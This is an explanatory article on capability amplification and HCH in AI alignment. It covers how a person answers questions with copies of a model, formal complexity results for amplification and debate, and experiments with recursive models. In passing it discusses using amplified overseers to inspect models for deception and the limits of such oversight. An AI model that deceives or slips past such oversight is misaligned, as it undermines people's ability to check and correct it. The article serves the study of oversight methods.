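# The amplified version of a model: a person answering questions with the help of copies of the model

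## What the amplified version of a model is

The amplified version of a model is a question-answering system that consists of a person and an AI model. The person receives a question, may ask the model questions of their own, and then writes the final answer. Researchers denote the system Amp(M), where M is the model. They hope Amp(M) can answer questions that M fails when asked directly. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the idea in 2016 under the name capability amplification and developed it further in 2018 with colleagues at OpenAI.

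People want such a system because training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing, and for some tasks nobody can supply one. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but neither can grade an economic policy or the defence of a large computer network without waiting a long time for the outcome. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and proposes using Amp(M) to supply the missing signal. The person answers the hard question by way of easier ones, and M learns from the result. Alternating between amplification and training in this way is called iterated amplification. Christiano and Amodei, announcing the work for OpenAI, described it as a way for people to indirectly supervise tasks they cannot perform or judge themselves. *An overview of 11 proposals for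 building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) also uses Amp(M) for oversight, in which a person helped by an earlier version of M inspects the newly trained version for deception and other dangerous behaviour. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still presents amplification as a way to build a training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones.

### The person, the model and its copies

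The person is called H. H reads the original question, chooses what to ask the model, and decides the final answer. M is the model, which can be any trained system that takes in a question and returns an answer, not only a chatbot. Some papers call it X or A. In the 2018 experiments, X was a small network that began by answering at random and learned to solve puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a graph.

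A copy is a separate run of M with its own context, the text that the model works from. If H asks five questions in five fresh runs, H has used five copies. One copy's output reaches another only if H passes it on. All the copies have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so using several copies is like consulting the same expert afresh each time rather than a panel of different experts.

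H has oracle access to M. The phrase comes from the theory of computation, where an oracle is a black box that answers a query in a single step. Hubinger uses it in a second piece from 2020, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, where he examines how hard a problem various training proposals could handle in principle and treats H as a reasoner of limited power who can consult much stronger models. For a real H, oracle access means being able to ask M questions and read its answers without seeing how M arrived at them. This puts H in a weak position, because sub-answers come without supporting reasons, and any reasons H asks for also come from M.

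In mathematics, an operator turns one function into another, as differentiation turns x² into 2x. The amplification operator turns one question-answerer, M, into another, Amp(M). Because Amp(M) is also a question-answerer, H can use it as the new assistant and apply the rule again. Repeating this without end leads to HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an enormous tree of people who consult one another.

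### Salt and sugar

In Christiano's example, the question is "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" The model answers "I don't know" when asked directly. H has twenty seconds to answer with the help of copies of the model.

H first asks a copy how to quantify water-solubility, and the copy answers that one measures how much of a substance will dissolve in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much table salt dissolves in a litre of water and gets the answer 360 grams. H asks the same question about sugar and gets 2 kilograms. H divides the amount of sugar by the amount of salt, gets a little over five and a half, and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

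Any current chatbot can answer this question directly, so the example matters only for its structure. The model had every fact the answer needed, but H had to supply the step of retrieving the facts one at a time and comparing them. H did not need to know anything about solubility, and even the method of comparison came from a copy. But H also could not have noticed a wrong number. If the copy had returned 36 grams for salt, H would have reported just as confidently that sugar is more than fifty times as soluble.

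### Three statements of the rule

Christiano's 2016 version uses policies instead of models. A policy is any mapping from inputs to outputs, so the term covers a system that acts over many steps as well as one that answers questions. The task is to use a policy A to build a better policy, written A⁺. The people building A⁺ may start as many agents running A as they like, copy them and let them talk to each other. They may also think for themselves and use any other tool they have. The only hard limit is time, which Christiano sets at a day as an example. He supposes that each run of A takes a second, so a day allows 86,400 runs in sequence, and more if some happen in parallel. A may be the empty policy, which never does anything, in which case A⁺ is whatever the people can build from scratch.

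Christiano and colleagues narrowed this down to a procedure that a computer could run thousands of times. In Amplify^H(X), H receives a question Q and asks a sub-question Q₁ that would help answer it. The model X returns an answer A₁. H reads it and asks the next sub-question, and so on for k rounds, with k fixed in advance. Then H gives the final answer A. The full record of one session is the list (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). Since H picks each sub-question after reading the earlier replies, H can change the plan along the way, as could have happened in the salt example if the first copy had proposed some other measure.

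Hubinger defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Hubinger adds in a footnote that M can stand in for H some of the time, more often when M is confident.

| | A⁺ | Amplify^H(X) | Amp(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Christiano, 2016 | Christiano and colleagues | Hubinger |
| What the rule takes in | any policy, including one that acts over many steps | a question-answering model | a question-answering model |
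| Copies | any number | k sub-questions, with k fixed | unspecified |
| Time limit | a day in general, twenty seconds in the example | none stated | none stated |
| Other tools | anything to hand | correct look-up of basic facts, in the experiments | unspecified |
| Who plays H | the people running the process | a human expert by definition, a hand-written program in the experiments | a human, or M for part of the time |

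In all three, the model is a component that a larger process calls on, and the same rule applies whatever model one plugs in. AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, also has an amplifier, in which a search procedure consults a neural network many times and chooses better moves than the network would by itself. AlphaZero can do without a person because the rules of the game determine who won. Christiano and colleagues point out that a question about policy or design has no such external test. The standard for a good answer exists only in how H chooses sub-questions and weighs the replies, so the process would have no standard without H.

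The row on tools matters because, under the 2016 rule, H might spend the day in a library and never consult A. A⁺ would then do much better than A, but we couldn't tell from the comparison what A had contributed. The empty policy is the extreme case, since all of its improvement comes from the people. It therefore makes sense to compare Amp(M) with both M alone and H alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the combination does better than either. The literature is somewhat inconsistent about which of the two is being amplified. Christiano's notation puts the plus sign on the model, while *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the process as amplifying the competence of the human supervisor.

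### What the definition leaves open

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's programme, complained of "a lot of free variables". Christiano's replies settled individual objections but, in Yudkowsky's view, made other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky could not find one consistent setting of the variables that made the whole scheme work. His complaint was about the entire plan for training safe AI, but it also applies reasonably well to the operator, which is one part of that plan. "H answers with access to M" could describe anything from a person asking one idle question to a person directing ten thousand runs from a written plan.

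Many different schemes can count as amplification. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied the problem with human workers in place of model copies, defines an amplification scheme as f(x, n), an algorithm that solves a task x with at most n calls to a worker who has fifteen minutes per call. This definition covers a scheme that gives the task to one worker and returns the reply, a chain in which each worker leaves notes for the next, and a tree in which workers put questions to further workers. These schemes differ enormously in what they can do. Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of work would reach that quality, but the formula alone comes nowhere near providing one.

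Amp(M) does not have to be better than M to fit the definition. Improvement is the goal of the design, but a badly designed procedure, or one in which H asks foolish questions, still counts as an instance of the operator. H can make Amp(M) exactly as good as M by always forwarding the original question to a copy and repeating the reply word for word, or exactly as good as H alone by ignoring the copies. These options set a rough lower limit on how well Amp(M) performs, although H has to know when to use each one.

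Christiano defines "better" through an ordering of policies: A ranks at least as high as B if we are at least as happy with A as with B in every situation that we think might come up. This test is strict enough to leave many pairs unranked. If A⁺ is better than A at chemistry but worse at questions of tone because it splits them into pieces, neither policy ranks above the other. The ordering also depends on who "we" are. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where H has to decide how to weigh different kinds of benefit and which risks are acceptable. Two people with the same copies and the same sub-answers could pick different designs, and each could consider the other's Amp(M) the worse system.

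Christiano states that the amplified model A⁺ will use far more computing and time than A. Even in the toy experiments of 2018, one amplified answer took between three and ten calls to the model and to the program that stood in for H. Amp(M) is therefore poorly suited to anyone who wants quick replies, which is why its advocates want to train a model to give the same answers in a single call.

M's weights are the same after H's session as before, and if H leaves, the extra ability is lost. Some recent work uses the word "amplification" for a related method that also leaves the model unchanged but involves no person. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempted each of a set of software-repair tasks eight times. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks, and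 at least one of the eight succeeded on 79.0%. An automatic selector, which could not see the hidden tests that decide correctness, reached 76.4%. In that design the copies all attempt the whole task, whereas H gives them smaller questions. But in both cases a good answer helps only if it is selected, which in Amp(M) is H's job, and the paper reports that the gain can shrink or vanish when the signal for selecting is weak.

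### Can a person coordinate the copies?

The approach depends on an assumption that Christiano and colleagues state explicitly: a human can coordinate several copies of a model so that they perform better together than one copy does alone. In the transit system example, this means H could have some copies estimate costs and others work out how well each design serves different groups of residents. After reading their reports, H would reach a sounder verdict than a single copy making a snap judgement.

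Christiano and colleagues liken H's job to running a team of people and argue that it is easier in three respects. First, the collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, a company manager would call it a waste, but the model can still learn from the result. Second, the copies need not work at the same time. Many tasks are hard to split among people working in parallel, but here each copy can start when the previous one has finished. Third, the copies have no careers and are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so H has no office politics or clashing incentives to manage. Human organisations face all of these problems and still often outperform individuals, which Christiano and colleagues take as support for the assumption.

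The point about inefficiency is the strongest, at least where Amp(M) serves as a training target, because small gains can add up over many rounds. It is much weaker where Amp(M) serves as an overseer, because someone who judges a dangerous plan 10% better than M does may still approve it. The point about incentives describes the aim of the training, which a trained model may not achieve.

The 2018 paper leaves out one way in which copies of M differ from a human team. A firm gets much of its strength from employing people with different expertise, such as engineers and accountants, who remember last week's meeting. Copies of M start with no memory of earlier work. They also share one set of weights, so they all lack the same facts, and only H brings anything different to the team.

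There are also cases in which the assumption certainly fails, and Christiano constructed one. Suppose that H's brain contains a random function f, which takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns a single 0 or 1. The only way to evaluate f is to read the string to H, one digit per second. If the procedure lasts N seconds, H can evaluate f only on strings of at most N digits. If a model can already evaluate f on every string of N digits, no number of copies of it will let H evaluate f on a string of N + 1 digits. Running the operator again does not help, because H has the same N seconds in every round. This limit does not matter if f is noise. But if f encodes something useful for predicting the world, a system built by amplification could lose out to a rival that acquired the same knowledge another way.

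In 2016 Christiano rated capability amplification as less tractable than the other problems on his list and said it might contain the hardest part of alignment. By 2018 he and his co-authors thought the method would likely carry over to real tasks, but they left a convincing demonstration to future work, and their experiments did not test the assumption because a program split the questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. A person with a model's help also may not do better than one without it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people with such help corrected fewer of the model's errors than people working without it.

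## Choosing the rules: questions, messages, memory and depth

How much the copies can help H depends on the rules of the session. Whoever builds Amp(M) has to decide how many questions H may ask, how much time H has, whether a copy remembers earlier questions, how long a message may be, whether a message may point to text in a shared store, and whether copies may consult further copies. Some of these choices mostly affect how much time and computation a session takes. But message length and depth (the number of levels of copies consulting copies) determine which problems the system could solve even in principle.

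### Christiano's four schemes

Christiano's 2016 essay describes four schemes, each looser than the one before. He gives the leading role, which H has in Amp(M), to an agent that runs M.

In the simplest scheme, a copy of M reads the task and writes a hint, and the leader then reads both and acts. Christiano argues that the pair has twice as long to think as a single run, and that the hint only has to be better than nothing. The scheme has no defence against a misleading hint, since the leader cannot ask a follow-up question.

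Christiano next allows the leader to ask questions. The leader can create an agent, which gets an ID number, put a question to it, read the reply, and continue until ready to act. The hint scheme is the special case with one agent and one fixed question. Agents keep their state between questions. If an agent has explained how to measure solubility, that exchange is still in its context, so the leader can just ask "and for sugar?" The leader can also duplicate an existing agent to try two follow-ups without either affecting the other.

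Without memory, H has to spell out every question in full, as in the salt example. But M then behaves like a mathematical function, giving the same answer (or the same spread of answers) to the same question regardless of what H asked before. The proofs later in this section depend on that. Forgetting can also help H catch mistakes. Debate is a related method in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Barnes and Christiano proposed letting each debater question copies of the other that cannot see what earlier copies answered. A debater with an invented story then has trouble keeping it consistent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit this change with greatly widening the range of problems that debate can handle.

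The third scheme is recursion, in which every agent, not only the leader, may create and question other agents. Messages may also contain pointers, which are short references to other agents. For example, one agent could hold the opening of a long document and a pointer to the agent that holds the next part. Sending a pointer to the first agent then passes on the whole document, even if it is far too long for any single agent to read.

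The most permissive scheme, which Christiano calls universal, adds a large external memory and the ability to run programs on it. The leader learns where the task is stored in the memory and need not read all of it. An agent can run a program over the memory or ask a question about a stored object, such as whether an array looks different from random bytes, sending only a pointer to it. The leader can finish by naming a program whose output becomes the final answer, so the answer can be longer than anything the leader has read. Christiano later settled on a formal version of this scheme, called meta-execution, as his best proposal. Since a good enough program could do the whole task without M, any comparison with H alone should let H use the same programs.

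Recursion is attractive because H's time is limited. Christiano suggests that eight hours might be a realistic session. If H did nothing but read for eight hours at 250 words a minute, H could read 120,000 words, or forty reports of 3,000 words. More queries would then be useless unless someone condensed the replies, which copies that consult other copies can do.

### What one application can do

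Complexity theory offers a way to compare these rules. It sorts yes-or-no problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning roughly n^c steps for some fixed c. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats H as a polynomial-time algorithm that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. H can follow any strategy within this limit, so the question is what H could do with the best possible instructions.

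With M as an oracle, this H can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with the same oracle, a class written P^M. When M is very powerful, P^M is large, but mostly because of what M can solve on its own.

When M is itself a polynomial-time algorithm, one application does not leave P. Suppose that H takes at most n^a steps. H then has time for at most n^a questions, each at most n^a symbols long. Suppose also that M takes m^b steps to answer a question of length m. Each answer costs at most n^(ab) steps, and the whole session costs at most

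n^a + n^a · n^(ab),

which is roughly n^(a(b+1)). This is a higher power of n than before, but it is still a fixed power.

The same argument works for a second application, with Amp(M) in M's place. If a = 2 and b = 1, the bound is n^4 after one application, n^10 after two and n^22 after three. Any fixed number of applications gives a fixed power of n, so the result stays in P. The result can fall outside P only if the number of levels grows with the input. If everyone asks two questions and the tree has n levels, its bottom level has 2^n people, and for n = 300 that is more people than there are atoms in the observable universe.

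A single application can still be very useful. Going from n steps of work behind an answer to n^4 would be a huge gain for users, even though complexity classes are too coarse to reflect the difference.

### HCH as a fixed point

HCH is the result of removing the limit on depth. Formally it is a fixed point of the amplification operator, a model for which M = Amp(M). Hubinger writes H(q, M) for the answer that H gives to question q with access to M, so a fixed point satisfies

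M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

He connects this equation to training through a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The loss is the average of −log of the probability that M assigns to the answer H(q, M). It reaches zero only when M gives H's answer to every question with certainty, which means that M satisfies the fixed-point equation.

Christiano also defines a sequence of policies that starts from the empty policy, written ∅. Amplifying it once gives ∅⁺, a person working without any model. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, a person who can consult people working without any model, and so on. Each policy is a computation that uses only H, many times over. Christiano argues that under mild conditions the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which he describes as very similar to HCH. Nobody could compute Ω, but it has a short definition in terms of H.

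Ω also limits what the whole approach can achieve. Christiano calls a policy C reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. If Ω cannot do something, no amount of repeated amplification reaches a policy that can, so questions that cannot be answered by splitting them up are a serious problem.

The equation M = Amp(M) does not always determine M. If H forwards every question to a copy and repeats the reply, every model is a fixed point, including one that answers "seven" to everything. To rule this out, H has to make some progress on each question, so that every chain of questions ends in one that H can answer directly.

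HCH has two versions, which differ in what a message may contain. In weak HCH, messages are ordinary finite text. Since H has only polynomial time to write and read, each message is at most polynomially long. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers to further text, and that text may contain pointers too.

### Running a computer on people

To find out what weak HCH can do, Hubinger shows that H can use M to run any computer program. He models a computer as a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. The machine stops when it enters a state marked "accept" or "reject".

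*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* begins with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, H and the copies can simulate a Turing machine that solves it. When H receives the original question, H asks a copy what the machine will answer from its starting state, and repeats the reply. Other questions describe the machine in the middle of a run by giving its state, the symbol under the head, and the tape on either side. For these, H looks up one rule and works out the next step. If the machine stops there, H reports whether it accepted or rejected. Otherwise, H sends the updated description to a copy and repeats the reply.

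H can do all of this in polynomial time. Looking up the rule takes a fixed amount of work, and most of the effort goes into copying the tape, which is polynomially long because the machine uses only polynomial memory.

The answer is correct by induction on the number of steps left. When one step remains, H takes it and sees the result. Suppose M answers correctly whenever i steps remain. With i + 1 steps remaining, H takes one step and asks a copy of M a question with i steps remaining, so H gets the correct answer and repeats it. At the fixed point, M gives the same answers as H, so M is also correct with i + 1 steps remaining.

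Simulating a machine that runs for a million steps takes a chain of about a million people, each of whom can apply one rule and pass a page to the next person without understanding the problem.

This strategy reaches only PSPACE because the whole tape has to fit into one message. Hubinger soon found a way around this limit, and on 22 July 2020 he published a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in 2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c. A reader had sketched the same improvement in the comments on his first post. A machine that runs for that long can fill far more tape than any message could hold, so H asks about one cell at one moment and never describes the whole tape.

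The new strategy uses two kinds of question. One asks for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after i steps. The other asks for the symbol that lies j cells from the head after i steps. To answer the first kind, H asks copies for the state and symbol one step earlier and for the symbols in the two neighbouring cells. H then applies the machine's rule to find the new state and which cell the head has moved to. To answer the second kind, H asks for the earlier state and symbol, works out which way the head moved, and adjusts j to match. If the head has just written in that cell, the rule gives its new symbol. Otherwise the symbol has not changed, and H asks a copy what it was one step earlier. At i = 0, H answers both kinds from the starting position.

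These questions are short because i and j can be written as ordinary numerals. A run of 2^100 steps could use more tape than anyone could store, but the number 2^100 has only 31 digits. To answer the original question, H calculates an upper limit on the machine's running time and asks what state the machine is in at that step. Hubinger has the machine stay in its final state after it halts, so the reply is always "accept" or "reject".

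Pointers remove the remaining limit. In strong HCH, H represents the tape to the left and right of the head as two linked lists, in which each cell comes with pointers to its neighbours. Moving the head one place changes only a few pointers, so each move takes H the same small amount of work however long the tape is. H can then simulate any machine that eventually stops, however much time or memory it uses. Strong HCH therefore reaches R, the class of decidable problems, which are those that some program always answers correctly in finite time. The machine has to stop because otherwise the chain of questions would never end, and the fixed-point equation would not determine M's answer.

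The result for R assumes that a pointer is one small item, however much text the store holds. But an address in a store of N items needs about log₂ N bits, so in a large enough store even the addresses would be too long for H to copy. This is a minor limitation for any store that people could build.

By the same accounting, a model that imitates H working alone reaches only P, and basic debate reaches PSPACE. Two methods closely related to amplification reach the same level as weak HCH. In one, H scores M's answers instead of supplying answers for M to copy. The other, recursive reward modelling, trains a separate model to predict such scores.

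### A model that calls itself

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves a parallel set of results with no person involved. Its recursive model is a single language model that plays both H and M, using two extra actions. It can call itself on a sub-question, which pauses the current context and opens a new one containing only the sub-question. It can also return an answer, which closes the current context, discards the working in it, and adds only the answer to the paused context.

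Yang and colleagues want to limit how much context the model has to read at any one time. They call the length of the longest single context the local space, S. Paused contexts do not count towards S because they can be kept in ordinary storage, although there may be very many of them.

With unlimited depth, local space proportional to S is enough for any computation that takes time 2^O(S), where O(S) means "at most a constant times S". S must be at least the input length n, because the model has to read the input. The proof resembles Hubinger's cell-by-cell strategy. Separate functions give the machine's state at time t, the position of its head, and the symbol in a given cell, and each function calls others for the values it needs from time t − 1. Each context only needs to hold the input, the time, the position and a few returned answers. Yang and colleagues also show that an idealised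 language model of fixed size, with exact arithmetic, could carry out each step.

Depth turns out to be essential. The table sets their results beside Hubinger's.

| Depth of calls | What local space S is enough for | If S is polynomial in n | Counterpart with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| no calls | time S, and at most about S² | P | imitating H working alone |
| a fixed number of levels | memory S | PSPACE | passing on the whole tape |
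| unlimited | time 2^O(S) | EXP | asking about one cell at a time |

Yang and colleagues prove that a fixed number of levels of copies does no better than the best method that keeps everything in a single context, for example by replacing earlier work with a summary. They say this limit applies to several existing systems, including Recursive Language Models, whose copies do not call further copies.

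The middle row is consistent with the earlier result that one application of the operator to a polynomial-time M stays in P, because the two results limit different things. Yang and colleagues limit the length of each context but allow exponentially many short contexts in turn. The earlier result limits H's session, which is too short to get through that many. Hubinger's whole-tape strategy uses an exponentially long chain of people, but it belongs in the middle row because each person only repeats the next person's reply. They have no other work to do after that reply, so they don't have to be kept waiting for it.

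Running the cell-by-cell method exactly as stated would take an impractical number of calls. Yang and colleagues give a bound that grows as 4^T for a machine that runs for T steps. For T = 100 that is about 10^60 calls, although there are only about ten thousand different questions to ask. The system asks the same questions repeatedly because each context is closed as soon as it has answered. Storing each answer the first time would reduce the total to 2^O(S), but the basic rule of calling and returning has no shared store. External memory like that in Christiano's universal scheme would provide one. Even with a store, the depth may have to be exponential.

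Yang and colleagues also prove upper limits. If a fixed program manages the calls in some more elaborate way, and no run holds more than L symbols at once, the system can solve only problems that take time 2^O(L), as long as its models and tools are no more powerful than that. This is plausible because there are only 2^O(L) different texts of length L, so a computer could in principle tabulate the answer to every possible sub-question. The same reasoning applies to weak HCH if no message exceeds some fixed power of the original question's length. Weak HCH can then solve at most the problems in EXP, whereas Hubinger had proved only that it can solve at least those.

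None of these theorems is about whether training would produce a model that splits problems the right way. Yang and colleagues ran two experiments on that question, and in both they trained on worked examples of the correct procedure.

The first experiment used satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. In one puzzle, the variables are whether each of five scientists joins a project. The model first tries having one of them, Alice, join and calls itself on the rest. If that leads to a contradiction, the call returns "No" and the model tries leaving her out. Each context includes the original puzzle and the choices made so far. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on easy and medium puzzles with at most 15 variables and tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of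 three difficulty levels. The hard puzzles had 31 to 50 conditions, more than any in training.

| Accuracy on SAT puzzles (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The score of 64% on hard puzzles is unlikely to come from guessing, which would get 64 or more right out of 100 less than 1% of the time. But the comparison with larger models provides little evidence about recursion itself, because the larger models received only a prompt, while the small one had trained on the exact search procedure. The larger models' scores also come from an earlier benchmark paper, and those models were well behind the best ones by 2026. A fairer comparison would be with the same small model trained on the same searches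 written out in a single context.

The second experiment, by Yang and colleagues, makes that kind of comparison using Go on a 4×4 board, where an exact solver can determine whether the player to move can force a win. They trained three small models of the same design, each with 3.18 million parameters, on the same solutions, using a different format for each model. In the first format, each search was a single long transcript. The second, PENCIL, kept one context but erased each part of the search once it was finished. In the third, the recursive format, each position had its own context.

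| Go on a 4×4 board | Single transcript | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, familiar lengths (%) | 73.4 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole search correct, longer searches (%) | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
| Right winner by a valid search (%) | 81.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Right winner by any route (%) | 96.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

This is much better evidence, because only the format differs. The gap is widest on longer searches, where the single transcripts were about ten times as long as those in training. The recursive model never had to read more than 54 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The second-to-last row shows that all three models usually named the right winner on such a small board, sometimes after an invalid search, which is why the researchers looked beyond the final answer.

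The recursive model scored 38.5% on the longer searches in a test where the researchers supplied the correct text so far, including the correct replies from earlier calls, and checked whether the model predicted every next token. The score does not show that the model could finish 38.5% of these searches unaided, because a model working alone would have to continue from its own wrong replies. The researchers did run the models unaided, but only on positions like those in training. The longer searches averaged about 316 contexts each. If mistakes are independent and every search has that length, 38.5% corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 99.7% per context, which still leaves at least one mistake in most searches.

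### What the proofs assume

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a method reaches a class if, for every problem in it, H has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal M answer correctly. "Optimal" means that training has driven the loss as low as it can go on all questions. H cannot check the answer to a problem in EXP and can trust it only if M is optimal, which H cannot check either. *AI safety via debate* makes the same distinction for its own method. Debate reaches PSPACE with optimal play, but only NP if one counts just the problems whose answers a person limited to polynomial time can verify. NP is the class of problems, such as SAT, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

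A reader of Hubinger's post turned this into an objection. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P. Amplification at its fixed point would solve such problems, so no physical machine can reach the fixed point. The existing arguments that amplification is safe are about the model at the fixed point, so they don't establish the safety of anything people could train.

One reply in the thread disputes the use of P, since physical computers do solve problems outside P when the inputs are small. They lack a method that stays practical as inputs grow. Another reader took the polynomial-time H as an analogy for human ability. A person can solve a SAT problem with fewer than ten conditions, though SAT is thought to lie outside P, and nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, though multiplication is in P. On this reading, the objection's first premise becomes the claim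 that we can't build machines that solve problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The same reader compared the proofs to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Real systems never meet the ideal conditions, but a method that works under those conditions is a better starting point than one that doesn't.

Hubinger accepted that arguments about the fixed point do not automatically carry over to real models. He did not think this was necessarily bad news, but he said that amplification also needs guarantees that hold away from the fixed point. He thereby conceded the main part of the objection. The proofs are still a good way to compare sets of rules, because a rule that blocks an ideal M will also block a real one. But they do not show that a trained model is safe or accurate, which is most of what a user would want to know.

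The proofs also count each consultation of M as a single step, and one reader pointed out that a real M could not answer these questions in polynomial time. Nor does anyone expect H to answer a real question, such as which of two transit plans to choose, by having people manipulate symbols on a tape. A participant in the thread found the debate proof more convincing than the proofs for amplification because its two sides home in on the point where they disagree, which is how a real debate is supposed to work.

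Another reader raised a difficulty with using complexity classes at all. Suppose engineers want to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine, and nobody has written a good program for it. An AI system designs a clever algorithm and runs it. The problem was already in P, and the system helped by finding the method. Complexity classes depend on whether a method exists, not on how hard it is to find. Much of the help H wants from M may be of this kind, as when a copy suggested how to measure solubility, and the theorems in this section don't measure it.

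### Human judgement as a black box

The Turing machine proofs deal with exactly defined problems. Many of the questions people want amplification for, such as whether a contract clause is fair, depend on human judgement. Human judgement is a black box in the sense that we can ask a person for a verdict but can't examine and reason about the internal procedure that produced it.

This matters because some famous theorems fail when the computation can consult a black box. One of them states that a polynomial-time checker can verify any answer in PSPACE by questioning a single, untrusted, all-powerful prover. Its proof rewrites the problem as equations and tests them at numerical values that have no meaning in the original problem. A person who can say whether a clause is fair cannot say what the verdict would be if "fair" were replaced by the number 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that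 the theorem is false in this setting, and that efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

Irving, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal, concludes from this that, as a rule of thumb, a theorem about an oversight method is relevant to safety only if it still holds when everyone involved can consult a black box. Complexity theorists say such a theorem relativises.

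Hubinger's strategies for weak HCH appear to pass this test. The simulation goes one step at a time, so when the machine needs a human verdict, H can give one and continue. H has to read the question first. With the cell-by-cell strategy, H can collect it from copies one symbol at a time, as long as it is at most polynomially long. H cannot give a verdict that depends on reading all of an exponentially long text, even with pointers.

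Brown-Cohen and colleagues also criticise earlier proofs about debate for assuming that the honest side has unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a set of rules could appear to work even if an honest model could win only by searching every possible solution. In their own version, the honest side needs only about T log T steps to defend an answer that takes T steps to work out, and people have to judge only a fixed number of points however large T is. This version requires the model to be able to write out reasoning that a careful person could in principle check in full. The same criticism applies to the results for HCH, which assume an M that answers questions at the top of an exponentially deep tree in one go.

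Irving describes both amplification and debate as ways to speed up a large computation that could in principle be done slowly, by following every branch and doing an exponential amount of work. For amplification, the slow computation is the full HCH tree. Safety then depends on whether the slow computation and every slightly altered version of it would be safe, and on whether training produces one of those versions. A systematic bias in human judgement can make the first condition fail before training begins. The same H answers questions at every point in the HCH tree, so a bias in H's judgement recurs at every level, and a deeper tree has more places where it can affect the answer.

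## Splitting a question and combining the answers

The proofs about HCH assume that H has the best possible instructions for splitting every question. A real H has to work out how to split each question, and any advantage that Amp(M) has over M depends on how well H does this. H can plan more of the session before asking the first sub-question on some tasks than on others.

In wildcard search, one of the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018, H can plan every step before asking any sub-questions. A function f gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits. H has to find the total of f over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where a star can be either digit. H replaces the first star with 0 and asks one copy for the total, replaces it with 1 and asks another copy, and adds the two replies. H could send both sub-questions at the same time.

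The salt question needed an adaptive split, because H learned what to measure only from the first reply. Many tasks fall between a fixed split and an adaptive one. In another of the 2018 puzzles, H has to find the value of x from a list that defines variables in terms of earlier ones, with lines such as x := f(y, z). H always follows the same rule, but has to look up the definition of x before knowing which other variables to ask about.

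A fixed plan is easier to turn into a program, and it often lets the copies work in parallel. But if a reply shows that the plan was bad, H cannot change it.

### Powers of a permutation

A permutation σ rearranges a set of items by sending each item to exactly one place, with no two items going to the same place. Applying it k times in a row gives σ^k. Christiano and colleagues used permutations of up to 64 items and asked for σ^k(x), the item reached from x after k steps, with k below 64. "What is σ(x)?" is a primitive question, so H gets the correct answer by look-up and not from a copy. For larger exponents, H splits the work in half:

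σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. To find σ^13(1), H notes that 13 is twice 6 plus 1. H asks one copy for σ^6(1) and gets 3. H asks a second copy for σ^6(3) and gets 8. Then H looks up σ(8) and answers 5. H knew the plan from the start but could not write the second sub-question until the first reply came back, because that sub-question includes the 3 from the first reply.

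If M handles every exponent up to r, then Amp(M) handles every exponent up to 2r + 1, because halving any such number and dropping the remainder gives at most r. Look-up alone handles exponent 1, so applying Amp five times raises the limit to 3, 7, 15, 31 and then 63.

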